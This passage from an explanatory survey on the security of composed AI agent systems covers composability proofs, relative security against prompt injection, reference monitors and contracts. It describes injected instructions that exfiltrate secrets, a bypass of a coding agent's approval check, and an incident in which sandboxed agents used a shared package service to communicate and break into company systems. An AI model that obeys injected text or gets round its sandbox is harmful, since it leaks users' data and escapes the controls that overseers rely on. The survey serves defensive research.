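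For two parties, one solution is a common reference string, a public string that a trusted process draws at random. In the proof, the simulator generates the string, so it can plant a trapdoor, such as a decryption key that lets it read committed values. In the real world, nobody has the trapdoor. Canetti and Fischlin gave one scheme that uses a fresh part of the string for every commitment and another that reuses a short string. The second scheme encrypts the committer's identity together with the data needed to open the commitment, so that another party cannot copy the commitment.

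The composition theorem assumes that each instance has its own string, but in practice sharing one is more convenient. *Universally Composable Security with Global Setup* (Canetti, Dodis and colleagues, 2007) showed that the guarantee then fails. If Alice proves something to Bob through an ideal trusted party, Bob cannot later convince anyone else that the exchange took place, but he can if she uses a typical zero-knowledge proof based on a public string. Canetti and Fischlin's first scheme also becomes malleable if two commitments use the same part of the string.

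Canetti and colleagues therefore strengthened the definition. In their version, the shared setup exists in both worlds and the environment can read it directly, so the simulator can no longer choose it. This makes commitment impossible again with any setup that provides only public information. Commitment becomes possible if the setup also supplies some private information, for example when each party registers a public key with a trusted authority and has access to the matching secret key. In *Universal Composition with Global Subroutines*, Badertscher, Canetti and colleagues later showed how to handle shared setup within the original framework.

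### Comparing an agent with one that ignores injections

Applying this method to an AI agent requires an ideal to compare it with, but nobody can specify exactly what a perfect assistant would do with every mailbox. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) avoids this problem by using a version of the agent itself as the ideal.

Dongol considers agents in which a trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads any untrusted content. A language model does the steps that need one, such as summarizing an email, and a monitor allows or denies every tool call and every read of untrusted content. Dongol compares this agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is "relatively secure" if any two possible values of the user's secrets that an attacker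 can tell apart using the real agent can also be told apart using some input to the reference agent.

Suppose Alice's assistant sends her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. This violates noninterference, because the assistant's messages depend on her private data. An attacker who writes "send your calendar" instead of asking for a meeting learns only what a genuine request would have revealed, so the attack does not violate relative security. If the assistant also holds a password reset code and an injected instruction makes it include the code, that does violate relative security, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

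Dongol lets the attacker choose which content the model treats as an instruction and when the model follows it, so the analysis doesn't rely on the model behaving well.

### When withdrawing tools is enough

Dongol's main theorem concerns a "fence", a rule by which the monitor withdraws tools as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. If the fence covers every tool that an injected instruction could call, and the monitor never gives those tools back, every fixed plan is relatively secure. The theorem depends on several conditions:

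- Each injected instruction causes a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and doesn't decide when to obey by looking at secrets or at the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or any refused requests. A difference in the number of messages does not by itself count as a leak.
- A trusted program carries out the plan, and the model can reach tools and untrusted content only through the monitor.
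- Tools return no data that depends on the call, which excludes a search engine that the attacker runs.

For agents that run in an endless loop, the theorem also requires that the model not obey injections forever.

The proof is simple in outline. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no injected instruction to follow. After that read, the monitor silently denies every injected call, so the attacker sees nothing and the reference agent can wait. At every other step, the two agents do the same thing.

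The fence must be in place before the untrusted content reaches the model. If an agent reads an email and then a secret while it still has its sending tool, an instruction injected through the email can make it send the secret before it gives up the tool.

Dongol analyzed 25 small example agents and checked the results with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the security of the other six depends on further assumptions, such as what the attacker can see. Many of the "secure" results cover only the one attack in the example. The table gives some of the results.

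| Defense | Result |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the web-fetching tool when the agent reads an email | Secure |
| Allow one message per run, with the planned reply after the untrusted read | Leaks, because an injected message can go first |
| Ask the user to approve the next use of the sending tool | Leaks, because an injected message can use the approval |
| Ask the user to approve the exact message | Secure unless the attacker can time messages |
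| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | Leaks unless the model respects the marks |

Timing matters in the fourth row because the monitor lets an injected message through only if it matches the approved one. If the injection tries to send a secret that equals the approved reply, the reply goes out one step early. An attacker who notices this learns the secret.

### What relative security leaves out

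A fence can make an agent useless for some tasks. For example, an agent that loses its sending tool when it opens an email cannot reply to that email. Relative security does not count this as a loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and cannot reply either. As Dongol points out, a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure by this standard, so developers must test separately whether the agent still completes its tasks. Canetti and Fischlin faced a similar problem. In their model the attacker controls delivery, so a protocol that never finishes can match an ideal system in which messages never arrive. Their impossibility theorem therefore covers only protocols that can finish.

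The basic definition can also accept a large leak. Suppose the plan lets an outsider submit one guess at a secret and tells them whether it is right. Some guess distinguishes any two secrets, so the agent counts as relatively secure even if an injection makes it send the whole secret, although each run of the reference agent answers only one guess. Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, rules this out by requiring that the reference agent's input not depend on the secrets. The fence theorem also holds for the stricter version.

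### How far the likeness to cryptography goes

Dongol and Canetti both call a system secure if an attacker gains nothing from it beyond what an ideal version would give. Canetti's theorem allows any number of protocols to run together, including ones not yet written, whereas Dongol's composition theorem joins one agent to one monitor. Dongol's theorem lets developers prove the monitor's obligations once and reuse the proof for every plan, but it does not cover connecting one agent to another.

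Dongol's framework also excludes multi-agent systems, tools that an attacker has poisoned, and agents whose model chooses every call. Agents of the last kind have no fixed plan, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. The agents in Li and colleagues' experiments resemble this kind, since their models decided during the task which skill to run next.

Even adding or removing a tool can make a relatively secure agent insecure. Removing a tool can do this if the reference agent needed it to disclose the same information by design. For adding a tool, one of Dongol's example agents looks up an account number and then summarizes an email. It is relatively secure with only the inbox tool or only the web-fetching tool, but with both, an injected instruction can make it send the account number to the attacker inside a web address.

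## What must hold for the parts of an agent to compose

Few of the parts that engineers connect meet a condition as strict as restrictiveness or universal composability. Tinto (1992), in *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems*, a report for the US National Computer Security Center, therefore began with the policy that the whole system should enforce. Nobody connects a video recorder, a carburetor and a toaster, Tinto remarked, and then asks what policy they enforce. The method has three steps:

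1. Divide the system's policy among the parts, so that each has a share to enforce.
2. Build each part and check it against its share.
3. Show that the shares together add up to the policy.

The third step is possible because the shares came from the policy. If designers start with a list of security features instead, evaluators can only confirm that the features are present, which is little evidence that the system is secure.

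Tinto found layered systems easier to reason about than systems of peers. In a system of peers, one part might identify users, another control access to files and a third keep the audit log. The last two both need to know who the user is, so evaluators have to check every exchange between the parts as well as the parts themselves. In a layered system, each layer enforces a complete policy over the resources it provides, and trusts nothing above it. For example, an operating system can provide files, and a database built on those files can add rules about individual records. Once evaluators have checked the lower layer, they don't need to return to it, because a higher layer can act on it only through an interface they have already tested against hostile use.

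This works only if each layer is a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access, resists tampering and is small enough to analyze thoroughly. Information may move both up and down, but the lower layer's correctness must not depend on the upper layer's. Tinto warned against circular dependencies between parts. Tinto also conceded that the report's argument was informal, and that requirements such as fault tolerance might not fit a method designed for access control.

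### Why agents are hard to divide and check

Agents complicate each of the three steps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper, compares them with phone apps. An app's developer knows what the app is for and can request a fixed set of permissions. An agent receives its task in ordinary language, and the task can change along the way, so nobody can decide beforehand how to divide the policy. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" also does not specify what counts as sensitive.

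Checking that the model meets its share of the requirements is even harder, because the model has no exact specification. Tinto noted that a calculator can be correct whatever numbers people enter. Nobody can show the same for a language model, since prompt injection can change what it does.

At the third step, evaluators do not know which combination to examine, because the model chooses its tools during the run. The parts also exchange messages in natural language, which is often ambiguous. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies warned in 2026 that the parts of agent systems are often so tightly coupled that unnoticed incompatibilities can make the whole system fail.

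Even an exact description of an agent would not always make its behavior predictable. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. An algorithm that could always predict whether such an agent is safe could also determine whether any given program finishes, which no algorithm can do. If memory and running time are limited, prediction becomes possible in principle but remains intractable. They also prove that agents that are individually safe can be unsafe as a group.

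The theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer in every case. A check can still block every action it cannot show to be safe, if users accept that it will also block some harmless ones.

### Treating the model as untrusted

Systems security puts such a check in a layer below the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that engineers should treat the model as an operating system treats an unknown program. The model may request anything, and a reference monitor outside it decides which requests to allow. The security argument then doesn't depend on any assumption about the model, so it covers prompt injection, honest mistakes and bad intentions, and still holds when the developer installs a different model.

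The position paper argues that a predictable program should make the final decision using an explicit policy, rather than relying on models that are harder to deceive. It accepts that training prevents many attacks, but notes that a model's behavior can vary between runs and that attackers can search for inputs that get past it. A second model acting as guard has the same weakness, and attackers have defeated such pairs by tailoring one part of an attack to each model.

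Somebody must then write the policy in terms that the program can apply. Users care about purposes and consequences, but a monitor inspects commands and network requests. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places. It mistakenly exempted one routine network command, and a security researcher showed that an attacker could use it to extract secrets.

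Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, reduce this burden by asking the parties only for conditions that must always remain true. In their example, an agent arranging a trip may commit at most 2,000 euros in total, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent must attach to every tool call a formal proof that the call keeps these conditions true. A small program checks the proof and blocks the call if the proof fails. The untrusted side has to find the proof, which can be difficult, but checking it is easy.

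Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold for every agent, including a hostile one, because they assume nothing about the agent. Their theorem lets the agent choose each step as it goes, unlike Dongol's theorem about withdrawing tools. It covers only one agent under one contract, and it assumes that the tools' behavior is described accurately. It doesn't protect against errors in the contract itself.

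### When permitted actions add up to a violation

To enforce the total budget in that example, a monitor must keep track of earlier payments, because each payment can be acceptable even when the sum is not. Most deployed agents nevertheless rely on guards that judge each tool call separately. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) showed that a run can violate the user's policy even when every action in it is approved.

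Two agents each did a calendar task 60 times under each of three conditions. The user had consented to a limited amount of disclosure. The table shows how many runs disclosed too much, even though every action in them was permitted.

| Guard | Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Compares each action with the purpose of the task | 20 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Keeps a running total of what the agent has disclosed | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

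The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be due to chance. The guard that kept a running total stopped every violation and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs in two control conditions. Gemma-4 never disclosed too much, so the guards' weakness causes harm only with a model that does.

A running total is enough here because the limit is a safety property, which the guard can check from one run. Other policies are hyperproperties, which concern several runs together. For example, a user might let an assistant reveal which hours are free, but forbid it to use the reasons for the busy hours in choosing which free hours to offer. Any single offer could have come from an assistant that ignored the reasons. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of such a policy.

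Nine language models almost never objected when they judged the steps of one such violation separately, but eight of them recognized it every time when they saw two runs side by side. To detect such violations, designers must therefore compare runs or accept false alarms. Designers can also prevent the violations by keeping the reasons from whatever part writes the offer, though this requires an extra run and rules out any legitimate use of that information.

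Pandey and colleagues also audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 by comparing its runs and found no such violation in 80 scheduling episodes, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to 3.7%.

### Contracts between components

A monitor must also rely on information from other parts. A contract makes this reliance explicit by stating what a part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid information about the authorized limit, and the guarantee is that the agent stays within that limit.

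*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) applies contracts to the chain of controls between a model's proposal and its effect in the world. Suppose a gateway approves a payment to a merchant listed under a short name. An adapter then replaces the name with an account number and signs the result. The signature proves that the adapter produced the number, but not that the account belongs to the merchant. Even if the gateway and the payment service both do their own checks correctly, the money can go to someone else.

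In CONTINUITY, each part's contract lists its assumptions, its guarantees, the fields it must leave alone and the changes it may make. For each permitted change, the contract also gives a relation between the old value and the new one. For the payment, a trusted directory must sign a statement that links the merchant's name to the account number, and a verifier compares that statement with what the adapter did.

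The main theorem says that every protected effect has a verifiable record of authorization reaching back to an original grant, even if the model is hostile. It requires the signatures and other cryptography to be sound, and seven conditions to hold:

1. The chain starts with a grant from a trusted issuer.
2. An earlier part, or the original grant, guarantees everything that each part assumes.
3. Every change to a security-relevant field has a verified justification.
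4. Authority never grows without a separate grant, and untrusted data enters a protected field only with specific permission.
5. The approval covers the exact action that the system carries out.
6. Immediately before the effect, the system confirms that the approval is still valid and unused.
7. Every route to a protected effect passes through this final check.

The proof follows the chain from the initial record to the action. The first condition makes the initial record valid, and the next three ensure that each part passes on a valid record if it received one. The fifth and sixth connect the last record to the action, and the seventh rules out effects that arise in any other way.

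Zheng and Yang tested a prototype on 2,560 attacks, made from 32 kinds of fault in four settings, and none caused a harmful effect. The prototype also completed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred all 200 unclear ones for further approval. The best of the incomplete designs they compared combined a policy gateway with a final check of the exact action, and it let 65.6% of the attacks succeed. It never checked whether the action that reached the final check matched the one the gateway had approved.

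These figures show that the prototype does what its design requires. They do not measure how well it would resist real attackers, because Zheng and Yang chose the faults themselves and ran no language model. The theorem also covers only whether an action is authorized, not whether the data behind it is correct. If a trusted service misreads an invoice, the wrong amount will pass every check and the system will pay it.

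### Leaving no route around the check

The seventh condition, which security engineers call complete mediation, is hard to meet. Zheng and Yang prove that if even one reachable route to a kind of effect bypasses the final check, the guarantee for that kind of effect fails, however good the check is. An agent that is forbidden to email a file might still be able to send it through a browser, a command line or another agent. Engineers therefore have to look for every way the agent can produce an effect, and the list of its registered tools may not include them all.

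Even counting the routes is difficult. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system with built-in control of agents' tools, first claimed to cover all 123 routes it counted. A later count found 59 routes, 43 of which passed through a check, and the paper withdrew the claim.

Engineers can move the check closer to the hardware. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor on tool calls can check only the actions an agent declares, whereas one on input and output can check everything that leaves an isolated agent. But the lower-level monitor has less information about what the data means and whether the user wanted to send it. Kairos therefore delays some effects until it has more evidence. It cannot do this when the agent needs the result to continue, as with a request for a web page.

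Shared services can also undermine isolation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI during internal training and tests with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The agents ran in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but all of them could use a service that supplied software packages. They used it to exchange messages and make outside requests, then broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The position paper attributes the incident to the design of the barrier and concludes that mediation must cover everything a permitted service can do on an agent's behalf.

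### Teams that act less safely than one agent

Composition can also change how carefully agents behave when nobody attacks them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In each team for the two programming tasks, one manager split the work into eight modules, and eight coders each built one.

The first task was a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a condition that the instructions described as fatal if missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. It could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching 27 of them cost at least

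(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents thus had to choose between safety and cost. Srinivasan and colleagues measured safety by the share of cases caught, and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. The share was 59 percentage points lower for teams running on Claude Mythos Preview than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

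The second task was a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against views. Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest gap on the first task but the smallest on this one, at 3 points compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Testing a model by itself did not predict how a team of its copies would behave. In a third experiment, on ten consulting proposals, the gap was clear with Opus 4.1 but smaller or absent with most of the others.

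Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Averaged over the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams did. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was only 4 points, so these behaviors account for 84% of the gap. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviors but did not control them, so the percentages do not prove that the behaviors caused the gaps.

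In Tinto's terms, the manager had divided the work but assigned nobody to show that the parts together satisfied the policy. The most effective changes gave someone that job. A "safety lead" was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any module. Before the work began, the manager wrote a safety document setting out what the whole system had to achieve.

| Change to the team | Gain on sepsis task (points) | Gain on news task (points) |
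|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent in place of the team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The gains are averages over the five models. The lead alone substantially improved the sepsis program but had no clear effect on the recommender, where even the lead and the document together closed only part of the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, nor did telling every coder it was personally responsible for safety. Higher scores also had a drawback, because catching more cases meant spending more on treatment.

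Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and the live agents in Pandey and colleagues' calendar task ran on Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4. Newer models may behave differently.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing agents together in the arrangement they will work in, and over many rounds because some failures take time to develop. This requires someone who controls the whole arrangement, such as a safety lead. *Worse Together* (2026) found that groups can do worse when each user has a separate agent, and points out that systems that arise on their own may have no team lead. For example, agents that share a computing cluster or a code repository may belong to people who never agreed on a common policy.
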